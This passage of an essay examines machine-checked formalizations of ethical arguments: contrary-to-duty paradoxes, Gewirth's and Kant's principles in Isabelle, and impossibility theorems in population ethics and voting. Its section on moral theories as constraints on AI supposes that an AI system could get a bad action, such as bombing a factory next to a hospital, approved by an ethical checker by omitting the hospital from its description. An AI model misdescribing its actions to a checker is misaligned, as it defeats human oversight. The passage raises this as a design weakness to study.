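The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from a broken promise and reviews attempts to avoid it. One is to write the third sentence as O(h → a). This follows trivially from the first sentence, because no ideal world contains any harm, but so does "it ought to be that if you harm your neighbour, you do it again". Another is to allow conflicting obligations by dropping the assumption that there is an ideal world. But Oa and O¬a can then both be true only if there are no ideal worlds, in which case everything is obligatory.

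Dyadic deontic logic replaces O with a conditional operator, O(a/h), meaning "given h, it ought to be that a". On one common reading, O(a/h) is true if a is true at the best of the worlds where h is true, even if none of those worlds is good. The contradiction then disappears, because the best worlds of all contain neither harm nor amends, while the best worlds that contain harm also contain amends.

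José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed the dyadic logic used for both Gewirth and Kant below. It has two further kinds of obligation. Ideal obligations depend on the options people had, whatever they decided, and actual obligations depend on the options they still have, given their decisions. Once it is settled that you harm someone, your ideal obligation is still to do no harm and make no amends, but your actual obligation is to make amends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that Carmo and Jones don't make clear which kind of obligation should guide action. Both kinds can't guide action here, because nobody can comply with both.

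LogiKEy is a framework for experimenting with such logics in Isabelle. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) divides the work into three layers: logics embedded in HOL, moral or legal theories written in those logics, and applications. If a theory has absurd consequences, users can revise it or replace the logic.

Their example comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Its contract with a customer also requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. Suppose the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the rules then produce a contradiction, from which Isabelle proved that Mary, who has nothing to do with the case, ought to be killed. Benzmüller and colleagues then switched to a dyadic logic,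 Åqvist's system E, in which Nitpick found a model of the rules and a countermodel to the conclusion about Mary.

To make the switch, they had to load a different logic and rewrite the three rules as conditional obligations. To find out what the company should do now, a user of system E has to ask what it ought to do given that it has broken the law. An unconditional obligation in system E concerns the best worlds of all, where the company processed Peter's data lawfully and kept them. The encoded rules therefore imply that, unconditionally, it ought *not* to erase the data.

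### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all is committed to a moral principle. The argument depends on two goods. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced choice, and well-being covers life, health and the other general conditions for succeeding in what one does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it, each agent has to reason roughly like this:

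1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth pursuing. (Even a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.)
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to claim a right to them.
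6. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has the same right.

Gewirth thinks that an agent who rejects step 5 is inconsistent. Such an agent accepts that others may take away their freedom and well-being, and so finds it acceptable to lack what they must regard as indispensable. The resulting rule is that we should respect these rights in others as well as in ourselves, which Gewirth calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. He claims that every agent, reasoning from their own point of view, has to accept that all agents have these rights. He doesn't claim to deduce the rights from facts about human needs.

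### The Isabelle version

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized the argument in Carmo and Jones's logic. To represent the agent's point of view, they added part of David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them. In the combined logic, a sentence is true or false relative to both a possible world and a context, which consists of a speaker and the speaker's world. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context at that context's own world. The usual example is "I am here now", which nobody can say falsely, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used indexical validity to represent what Gewirth says every agent must accept, writing □ᴰp for "p is indexically valid".

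In their definition, I have a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having them. Gewirth had supplied the premises that people's purposes are good for them, that whatever they need for a good purpose is good for them too, and that everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. The proof also contains premises that he did not state:

- **Essence:** Anyone who is an agent is an agent in every context.
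- **Seeking the good:** ◇φ → O(φ / □ᴰGood(a,φ)). If φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case, given that it is indexically valid that φ is good for a.
- **Contingency:** Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them. (In this logic, nothing inevitable or impossible is obligatory.)
- **Ought implies ought to can:** If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
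- **Interference:** Somebody interferes with something if and only if it is no longer actually possible.

Isabelle proves from these axioms that my freedom and well-being are good for me in every context, and then that I ought to have them. It follows that my having them ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them. This is the right Gewirth wanted. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second. The first published version, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), had a weaker conclusion, that each agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof that, from every point of view, *every* agent has this right.

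Some of the added premises are open to doubt. Interference, for example, implies that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, some person is interfering with it. But there is a more serious problem with Seeking the good.

### An unused premise

The annotated code, *Theory GewirthArgument* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, lists the facts that each step uses. The proof starts by assuming that I act for a purpose and infers that the purpose is good for me. No later step uses either claim. The proof instead uses Seeking the good and a rule of the logic to show that something is good for me.

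The rule is that a conditional obligation can hold only if its condition and its content can be true together. The condition in Seeking the good is that "φ is good for a" is indexically valid. Indexical validity doesn't vary between worlds, so if the condition could be true, it is true. Seeking the good therefore implies that *every* possible state of affairs is good for everyone. My freedom and well-being are possible, so they are good for me even if I never act. The theorem is about agents, but the proof establishes the right for every individual, including stones if the theory covers them.

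The same reasoning applies to *lacking* freedom and well-being, which is also possible according to Contingency. The axioms therefore imply both that everyone ought to have them and that everyone ought to lack them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check that the axioms are consistent, but this couldn't reveal the problem, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows obligations to conflict. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe Seeking the good as the weakest implicit premise they could find.

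A simple repair is to make the premise an ordinary conditional: if it is indexically valid that φ is good for a, and φ could be either true or false, then φ ought to be the case. The argument is still valid, but it now needs the premise that I act. Because I act, Essence implies that I am an agent in every context. In every context I therefore have a purpose that is good for me, so my freedom and well-being are good for me too. The repaired premise no longer implies that I ought to lack them.

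### Why my right should commit me to yours

The best-known objection to Gewirth concerns step 5. Beyleveld defends Gewirth in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, but sets out the objection as Bernard Williams put it in 1985. Since I need my freedom, I have a reason to oppose anyone who threatens it. It doesn't follow that they have a reason to leave me alone, because my needs are not necessarily reasons for anyone else. A chess player has to protect her king, but she doesn't have to think her opponent shouldn't attack it. Williams adds that I could decline to make any claims about rights. He accepts step 6, because if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one.

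Christine Korsgaard makes the related point that consistency can force me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, as mine are for me, but it can't force me to share those reasons.

Beyleveld agrees that Williams refuted the argument Williams constructed, but denies that it was Gewirth's. In Beyleveld's reconstruction, I must accept that I ought to defend my freedom and well-being, because otherwise I fail to understand what it is to pursue a purpose. I can't defend them successfully if Brenda takes them away, so I must hold that she ought not to. Beyleveld then considers an agent who claims this right because of some special feature, such as intelligence. This agent would have to say that they would have no right without it. But agents must claim the right simply because they are agents, so being an agent has to be enough to have it.

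This is a good argument for step 6, which Williams had already accepted. The disputed inference is from what I ought to do to what Brenda ought to do, and the chess player still seems to be a counterexample. Beyleveld acknowledges that the argument is valid only if agents must act in accord with the necessary commitments of *all* agents, not just their own, and he argues that they must. Critics who think that a reason can bind one person absolutely without binding anyone else will disagree.

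The Isabelle version doesn't settle the dispute because, in it, whether something ought to be the case depends on the world but not on whose point of view we take. Even after the repair, the axiom "Seeking the good" goes from what is good *for a* to what ought to be the case without qualification, so the formalization assumes the inference Williams rejects.

Kaplan's contexts contribute little for the same reason. None of the axioms mentions the speaker of a context. The proof that every agent has the right is the same as the proof that I have it, with an arbitrary individual in place of "I". The step from my right to everyone's is easy because the axioms already apply the same impersonal "ought" to everyone's good.

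A fairer test would give each agent a separate "ought". Suppose the best worlds from Albert's point of view are those where he is free, whether or not Brenda is, and likewise for Brenda and her own freedom. Then Albert must hold that nobody ought to interfere with his freedom, but he doesn't have to hold this about Brenda's, and she is in the same position regarding his. This countermodel represents Williams's objection. To exclude it, a defender of Gewirth would have to add something like Beyleveld's principle, and the argument would then depend on whether agents must accept that principle.

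### Kant's test for maxims

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) uses Carmo and Jones's logic to formalize Kant's Formula of Universal Law. According to this formula, people should act only on maxims, or personal principles, that they could at the same time will everyone to follow. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G." An example is "When I need cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money."

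Philosophers disagree about how a maxim can fail the test. On one interpretation, it fails if the act would be impossible once everyone followed the maxim. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe promises, so promising would end. But this interpretation doesn't exclude killing a crying baby to get some sleep, because people could still do this if everyone did it. Singh therefore follows Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if everyone following it would defeat its goal. The maxim of killing a crying baby to sleep fails on this view because a mother who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and if all mothers followed the maxim, her own mother might have killed her.

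Singh's definitions come to this:

- **Willing:** A person s wills the maxim if, at every world where C is true, s does A.
- **Effective:** The maxim is effective for s if, at every world, G is true if and only if s wills the maxim.
- **Not universalizable:** If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective.
- **Universal law:** If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

Nitpick found a countermodel showing that the last of these does not follow from the base logic, so Singh added it as an axiom. Singh discovered that the axiom was inconsistent unless it was restricted to well-formed maxims. The restriction is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast, to eat breakfast." Singh sees the need for this restriction as a philosophical result, since such a maxim couldn't guide anyone's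 action.

Singh tried the system on three examples. The first was lying, where the goal requires someone to believe the lie. Singh assumed that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it, and Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited. The second was joking, which also involves saying something false, but with a goal that doesn't require anyone to believe it. The system classed joking as permissible.

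The third example is a famous objection to Kant. A murderer comes to your door looking for a friend who is hiding in your house, and Kant's view seems to forbid you to lie. Korsgaard replies that the murderer must be concealing his intentions, so your maxim is to lie to a liar. This lie would still work if everyone told it, because the murderer thinks you don't know what he is planning. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible.

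Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalization is faithful to Kant. They check, for example, whether obligations can conflict and whether the system can prohibit violence as well as false promises. The base logic passed none, a version based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and Singh's own formalization passed all eight.

### A definition that prohibits too much

Singh's definition of "well-formed" is much stronger than the explanation of it. The formula, ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)), must hold at every world. An ordinary conditional is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false, so a maxim is well-formed for s only if, at every world, the circumstances obtain, s does *not* do the act and the goal is *not* achieved. Nitpick's countermodel, which Singh prints, has this pattern.

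Since s never does the act, s never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it. This makes "If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" trivially true. Every well-formed maxim is therefore prohibited, including a maxim of helping one's friends. The eight tests could not detect this because, although three check whether the system can prohibit some kind of act, none checks whether it permits a harmless one.

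The assumptions in these proofs probably contradict each other, which would explain how Isabelle could prove that joking and lying to the murderer are permissible, since anything follows from a contradiction. The proof about the murderer uses only two assumptions, that the *murderer's* maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door, and neither is about your lie. Singh notes in a code comment that the assumptions about belief, which were supposed to represent Korsgaard's reasoning, are unused.

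The obvious correction is to require only that the circumstances hold without the act at *some* world, and without the goal at some world. Singh's examples would have to be rerun with that change, and the axiom might need further restrictions to stay consistent.

Even with a better definition, the user would have to describe the act, and describing it requires most of the moral judgement. The maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" would pass Kant's test, since lies told only by people called John Doe wouldn't destroy trust. To exclude it, somebody has to decide that names are morally irrelevant. Critics of Kant say that his test forbids a man to marry a man, because there would be no more children if every man did so. Kantians answer that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves.

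In both cases, people seem to choose the maxim because they already know which answer is right. Similarly, in the case of the murderer at the door, Korsgaard gets the result she wants by redescribing the lie as a lie to a liar. She accepts that her argument doesn't cover a murderer who openly announces his plans. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem.

### Double effect

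The doctrine of double effect also depends on how someone describes an action, because it treats intended harm differently from harm that is only foreseen. Roughly, it permits an action with a bad effect if the action is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good sufficiently outweighs the bad. In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalized versions of the doctrine in a logic that can express beliefs and intentions, and used an automated prover to apply them to trolley cases. Diverting a runaway trolley from several people towards one can satisfy the conditions, but pushing someone in front of it can't, because harming that person is the means of stopping the trolley. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think this approach would have to simplify a theory like Gewirth's considerably. Its users also have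 to specify what the agent intends and how good or bad each effect is, and those are often the points in dispute.

### Moral theories as constraints on AI

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped that their system could check the actions of other AI systems. In 2014 András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to limit what an artificial general intelligence would do. As Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the proposal, a system that recognizes itself and human beings as agents would have to respect everyone's freedom and well-being or contradict itself. They regarded their formalization as a first step towards assessing this idea and planned to give the theory to simulated agents and study how those agents behaved.

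Even if Gewirth is right, his argument is about what an agent must accept, not what it will do. People often contradict themselves and carry on, and a machine could do the same despite the proof. Engineers would still have to make the machine's actions reliably conform to the principle, and if they could do that, they could also do it for an unproved principle. A sound proof would be a reason to choose Gewirth's principle, but it wouldn't help to enforce it. The principle also needs further rules for conflicts, such as when the police restrict a kidnapper's freedom to protect a victim, and the formal theorem contains none.

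Benzmüller and colleagues have a more practical design, which doesn't rely on the AI system's own rationality. The system proposes an action, and a separate ethical reasoner tests it against explicit rules before the system can carry it out. The reasoner also explains its verdict, which fits Benzmüller's wider aim that machines should be able to defend their decisions with arguments people can assess. The design works however the AI system arrives at its proposal, so it could be used with a neural network that nobody fully understands.

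But the reasoner can only evaluate an action as it is described. Singh imagines a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The maxim could be "bomb a factory to shorten the war" or "bomb a factory next to a hospital to shorten the war", and the verdict may depend on which is used. If the AI system proposing the action also writes the description, it can get a bad action approved by leaving out the hospital. A separate language model could draft the description, but someone would still have to judge whether it included everything that mattered.

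The rules can be wrong too, as the problems in the Gewirth and Kant formalizations show. A reasoner that used the published Gewirth axioms would conclude both that people ought to have freedom and that they ought to lack it. One that used Singh's definition of "well-formed" would forbid every well-formed maxim. Singh says the system is not ready for deployment. For now, the design seems better suited to areas like data protection, where legislation already defines many of the relevant terms and a company can test the encoded rules on cases whose correct outcome its lawyers know.

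## Parfit's repugnant conclusion and the word "better"

Gewirth and Kant tried to prove that certain moral principles are true. Philosophers who study population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, have mostly proved impossibility theorems. An impossibility theorem is a proof that several attractive principles cannot all be true.

The standard example is the repugnant conclusion, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism, the view that the better population is the one with more total well-being, directly implies this. Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches the same conclusion from principles that people who reject total utilitarianism also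 tend to accept.

### The paradox in numbers

Suppose we can measure how good a life is for the person living it. A life at 0 is neutral, a life at 1 is barely worth living and a life at 99 is excellent. Compare three populations:

- **A:** 1,000 people at 99.
- **A+:** the same 1,000 people at 99, and another 1,000 at 1 whose existence affects nobody else.
- **B:** 2,000 people at 51.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total (102,000 against 100,000), a higher average and no inequality. So B seems better than A, although the average falls from 99 to 51.

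The same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 1, then puts everyone one point above the new average:

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 51 | 102,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 27 | 108,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 6 | 192,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | about 3.1 | about 3.2 million |

The argument uses three principles:

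- **Mere addition:** Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a population worse.
- **Levelling:** If two populations are the same size, and one has a higher total and shares it equally, that one is better.
- **Transitivity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

The gradual rounds aren't essential, since Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a proof that needs only one. For example, suppose 1,000 people are at welfare level 100. The first step raises them to 101 and adds 99,000 people at 1. The second step puts everyone at 3, which increases total welfare from 200,000 to 300,000.

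Parfit's own wording was slightly weaker. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) quotes a passage in which he writes that A+ is "not worse than A", that B seems better than A+ but worse than A, and that these three judgements "cannot all be consistently believed". "Not worse" is weaker than "at least as good" if some populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Thomas notes that, with the weaker premise, it follows only that the small happy population is *not at least as good* as the huge one. Someone who believes in incomparability can therefore avoid calling the huge population better, but still can't call the small one better, as most people want to.

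### The encoding in Isabelle

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) formalized the paradox in Åqvist's system E, the logic from the data protection example. System E ranks possible situations and bases each conditional obligation on the best situations that meet its condition.

In the encoding, A, A+ and B are propositions, and each may be true in several situations. "Better" is defined through permission. A is at least as good as B if A is permitted, given that one of the two is the case. A is better than B if, in addition, B is forbidden. The paradox then consists of three statements:

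- **P0:** A is better than B.
- **P1:** A+ is at least as good as A.
- **P2:** B is better than A+.

Parent and Benzmüller defend P0 by parity of reasoning. If B were better than A, the next population would be better than B for the same reason, and so on down to lives barely worth living. But someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion strictly needs to reject only one of these steps, and it need not be the step from 99 to 51.

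They tested the statements under different definitions of "best". Under the opt rule, a situation is best if it is at least as good as every alternative. Under the max rule, it is best if no alternative is better. The rules differ when two situations are incomparable, since both can then be best under the max rule but neither is under the opt rule. A third rule, from David Lewis, doesn't require any situation to be best, and it gave the same results as the opt rule.

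Sledgehammer finds a contradiction under the opt rule if the ranking is transitive. P2 implies that some B-situation is at least as good as every A+-situation and every other B-situation. P1 implies that some A+-situation is at least as good as every A-situation. By transitivity, that B-situation is also at least as good as every A-situation, so B is permitted when the choice is between A and B, which P0 forbids.

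Without transitivity, Nitpick finds a model with three situations. The situation with population A is better than the one with B, which is better than the one with A+, yet the situations with A and A+ are equally good. This fits Larry Temkin's 1987 argument that the paradox gives us reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive.

Parent and Benzmüller asked whether something less drastic would do, and tried three weaker conditions on the ranking:

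- **Quasi-transitivity:** "Better than" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be.
- **Interval order:** All situations are comparable, and "equally good" can fail to be transitive only in the way it does when differences are too small to notice. One more grain of sugar never changes the taste of a cup of tea, but a thousand grains do.
- **Acyclicity:** No chain of situations, each better than the next, leads back to its start.

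| Condition on the ranking | Opt rule and Lewis's rule | Max rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Contradiction if there are finitely many situations |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Transitivity | Contradiction | Contradiction if there are finitely many situations |
| Transitivity, all situations comparable | Contradiction | Contradiction |

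They conclude that we can keep part of transitivity, since replacing it with acyclicity or quasi-transitivity removes the contradiction, although replacing it with the interval order condition does not. In their summary, they say this holds whichever rule one uses, but their own results for quasi-transitivity under the max rule are an exception.

Sledgehammer proved the contradiction for finite cases of up to seven situations and ran out of time beyond that. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that, under the max rule, a transitive or quasi-transitive ranking can satisfy all three statements only if it contains an endless series of B-situations, each better than the one before. The annotated code, *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2026), confirms that an infinite model exists. This agrees with *On Some Weakened Forms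 of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent, 2024), which had shown that quasi-transitivity adds no new laws to the logic under the max rule, so it can't make consistent statements inconsistent once infinite rankings are allowed.

Parent and Benzmüller doubt that the infinite ranking really solves the problem. If every situation is worse than some other, none is best, so the max rule makes everything obligatory.

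### What the weaker conditions cost

Quasi-transitivity does not avoid Parfit's contradiction, though it looks like the most attractive escape because it keeps "better than" transitive. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the premise that A+ is at least as good as A.

The encoding avoids this only because a population can exist in more than one situation. Suppose that A exists in two situations, a₁ and a₂, while A+ and B exist in one each. Any two situations are equally good, except that B's is better than A+'s and incomparable with a₂. Quasi-transitivity holds trivially because there is only one pair in which one situation is better than the other. Given a choice between A and B, only a₁ is at least as good as every alternative. The opt rule therefore forbids B and counts A as better than B, although neither a₁ nor a₂ is better than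 B's situation.

This ranking satisfies P0 to P2, but it's hard to see why it should reassure anyone who thinks that A is better than B. Population ethicists compare populations "other things being equal", so that only the number of people and their welfare matter. That amounts to one situation for each population, and quasi-transitivity then produces the contradiction again.

Acyclicity does better, because even with one situation for each population, A can be better than B, B better than A+, and A and A+ equally good, as in Nitpick's three-situation model. But this works only if the extra people don't make A+ better than A. In Thomas's version, everyone in the original population also gains a point, so it is natural to say that A+ is better than A. That creates a cycle, which acyclicity forbids. The option that Parent and Benzmüller found is therefore available only to people who think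 that adding happy lives is at best neutral and who can also explain why the extra point doesn't make A+ better.

The advantage of acyclicity over dropping transitivity altogether is that any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats, so there is always something reasonable to choose. If instead A is better than B, B better than A+ and A+ better than A, every choice among them is a mistake. Under both views, however, a planner who could switch between populations would pay a little to move from A+ to B, and a little more to move from B to A. If A+ is as good as A, the planner would have no reason to refuse to move back to A+, and would end up where they started with less money.

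In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley calls giving up transitivity a "drastic step". He cites John Broome's view that transitivity is a truth of logic, and adds that even if it isn't, giving it up would force us to rebuild much of our theory of value and rational choice. Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept that consequence.

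### A hidden premise found by hand

Most philosophers who want to escape have looked at the other principles. Mere addition and levelling are both open to doubt, so Gustaf Arrhenius developed six impossibility theorems, several of which use weaker conditions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, presents the sixth, which he considers the strongest. Its five conditions are roughly these:

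- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, that one is better.
- **Non-Elitism:** Raising enough worse-off people can make up for lowering one better-off person *slightly*, to the level the others reach.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for lowering one person *slightly*.
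- **Weak Non-Sadism:** For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five. Such theorems depend on repeating small steps many times, as his first theorem shows most simply. One of its conditions is that a larger population can make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare. If we start with 1,000 people at welfare level 100, some larger population at 99 is at least as good, some still larger one at 98 is at least as good as that, and after 98 steps everyone is at 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at 3 would be better still, and therefore better than the original 1,000 people at 100,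 which is the repugnant conclusion.

According to Thornley, Thomas (2018) and Erik Carlson noticed that all six theorems rely on the premise that a finite number of slight drops leads from any welfare level to any lower one. Thornley calls this premise Finite Fine-Grainedness. The figures from 99 down to 1 also depend on it, since they place every life on a single scale.

A thought experiment by Roger Crisp casts doubt on the premise. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same slight amount. Many people still think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If the oyster's life could match Haydn's only by gaining love, autonomy or meaning, and these never come in slight amounts, the premise is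 false.

A lexical view makes this precise. It gives each life a pair of numbers (h, l), where h measures higher goods such as autonomy and l measures lower goods such as bodily pleasure. Lives are ranked by h, and l only breaks ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Suppose Haydn's life is (10, 50) and each day of an oyster's life adds (0, 1). An oyster's life of a million years still ranks below Haydn's. Calling Haydn's life infinitely good would work less well, because a one per cent chance of such a life would then have the same expected value as the certainty of one. With pairs, the chance is worth a hundredth as much.

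Lexical Totalism adds up both numbers across a population and compares the totals in the same way. A slight change affects only l, so no series of slight changes can turn Haydns into oysters. The view satisfies all five conditions of the sixth theorem, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion if lives barely worth living contain no higher goods. It accepts mere addition, since every good life adds to the total. It also accepts levelling, since it ranks populations by their totals. This no longer leads to the repugnant conclusion, because no number of oysters has a higher total than a population of Haydns. The view rejects Inequality Aversion, a condition in Arrhenius's second and third theorems. Roughly, the condition is that raising enough worse-off people, however little they gain, can make up for lowering better-off people to the same level, however much they lose. Thornley gives the example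 of a population containing people with lives as good as Haydn's and a vast number of oysters that live for 99 years. Replacing them all with oysters that live for 100 years would create perfect equality and benefit the oysters, but it isn't obviously an improvement.

The view's weak point is the claim that higher goods never come in slight amounts. People can lose their autonomy gradually, as many people with dementia do, and each day's loss seems slight. Jacob Nebel replies that what matters may be whether a life has autonomy or meaning at all, even if the boundary is vague. His reply is coherent, but it gives enormous importance to a boundary that nobody can locate.

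Thornley argues that even if welfare has such gaps, *risks* come in small steps. Suppose that no number of slightly happier oysters could make up for turning one Haydn into an oyster. Surely enough of them could still make up for raising the *probability* of this by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads would almost certainly never have done so, even if flipped a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang. But 10¹⁰⁰ such increases add up to certainty, so by transitivity, enough happier oysters would make up for the loss of a Haydn after all. Thornley uses this reasoning to construct versions of all six theorems for choices under risk. To escape these versions, lexical views must reject either transitivity or one of these trade-offs involving tiny risks.

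### Would formalization have exposed it?

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) verifies a central theorem about expected utility in Lean. It lists benefits of formal proof, including the removal of implicit assumptions that ordinary proofs may hide. This is true of assumptions a proof *uses*, but the premise about slight steps had a different role.

Arrhenius openly assumed that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two, and remarked that his conditions presuppose closely spaced levels. But "slightly" appears only in his informal wording. His exact conditions refer to neighbouring levels, whatever the distance between them. Thomas points out that close spacing makes the conditions more plausible, but that the proofs don't depend on it. A proof assistant given the exact conditions could therefore have verified the theorem without the premise that levels are closely spaced.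 If two neighbouring levels were those of Haydn's life and an oyster's, the theorem would still be valid, but readers would no longer have a good reason to accept Non-Elitism.

Formalizing the *informal* conditions would have been more revealing. With "slightly higher" as a separate relation, the proof needs a premise that slight steps connect excellent lives to barely good ones. Without it, the user would get stuck, much as Kirchner did with Zalta's theory. Arrhenius did consider one alternative to his assumption, namely that there is always another level between any two, and answered that one could then select a suitable finite set of levels. The lexical view fits neither the assumption nor the alternative, because it has infinitely many levels between an oyster and Haydn but none between an oyster that lives for five days and one that lives for six. Writing out the assumption might have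 prompted someone to look for such a case, but a person would still have had to think of it.

A proof assistant would certainly have caught another mistake, which Thomas found in Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem. Arrhenius's Weak Quality Addition condition lets the number of terrible lives depend on which other people exist, but the proof requires one number that works for every background population. Human readers easily confuse "for every population there is a number" with "there is one number that works for every population". The theorem holds with a slightly stronger condition.

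The order matters for Thornley's theorems too. In the comments on Thornley's (2021) forum post, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, MichaelStJules proposed a lexical view on which lower goods count for less and less as they accumulate, so that no amount of them outweighs one unit of higher goods. Thornley replied that this view satisfies only a weaker version of his conditions, in which the size of the acceptable risk can depend on the circumstances. His own version requires a single size that works in all circumstances. MichaelStJules answered that this requirement is easy to miss in informal summaries, that the theorems depend heavily on it, and that it isn't very intuitive. This is a fair challenge, and it is easy to state using the exact formulas.

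### Accepting the conclusion

An impossibility theorem shows that we have to give something up, and sometimes what we would lose with each choice, but not which choice is right. Arrhenius takes his theorem to challenge "the very existence of a satisfactory population ethics". But one of its conditions rules out a conclusion like Parfit's, and some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, think we should accept the repugnant conclusion. In a comment on Thornley's post, the economist Dean Spears objected to writing as though a satisfactory theory had to avoid it, and argued that a satisfactory theory is possible without that requirement.

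Arrhenius designed his later theorems to make this reply harder to defend. The *very* repugnant conclusion is that a population with any number of terrible lives can be better than one full of excellent lives, provided it also has enough barely good ones. For example, 1,000 people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of 100,000, while 1,000 people at −100 and 300,000 at 1 have a total of 200,000, so total utilitarians must prefer the population with the terrible lives. Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the original conclusion but reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

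New theorems can also change how hard a view is to accept. The discovery about slight steps made lexical views look like an easy way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and Thornley's work on risk made them harder to accept again. Deciding whether a view's implications are too bad to accept still requires moral judgement. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive. Thornley accepts both the repugnant and the very repugnant conclusion, because he thinks every alternative is worse. Arrhenius agrees with him about nearly all of the logic but disagrees about what we should believe.

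## Impossibility theorems about voting

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a few modest conditions on voting methods contradict each other. Researchers have since automated more of the work on such theorems than on any other normative subject, using computers both to check old theorems and to discover new ones. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, give three reasons why the field suits computers: it works from explicit principles, it deals with finite arrangements such as four voters' rankings of four candidates, and it needs only elementary mathematics. A principle such as "renaming the voters doesn't change the result" is already a mathematical condition, so formalizing it takes a line or two, whereas with Lowe, Spinoza and Kant, most of the work was deciding what the premises meant.

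### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three councillors rank three ways to spend some money:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Park | Pool |
| 2 | Park | Pool | Library |
| 3 | Pool | Library | Park |

Councillors 1 and 3 prefer the library to the park, 1 and 2 prefer the park to the pool, and 2 and 3 prefer the pool to the library. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle and yields no ranking.

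A points system avoids the circle. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, each option gets three points and all three tie. But suppose councillor 2 moves the pool from second place to last. The library then has four points and the park three, so the library beats the park, although no councillor has changed how they rank those two.

Call a list of rankings, one for each voter, a profile. Arrow considered methods that turn every possible profile into a ranking for the group, and two principles:

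- **Unanimity:** If every voter ranks a above b, so does the group.
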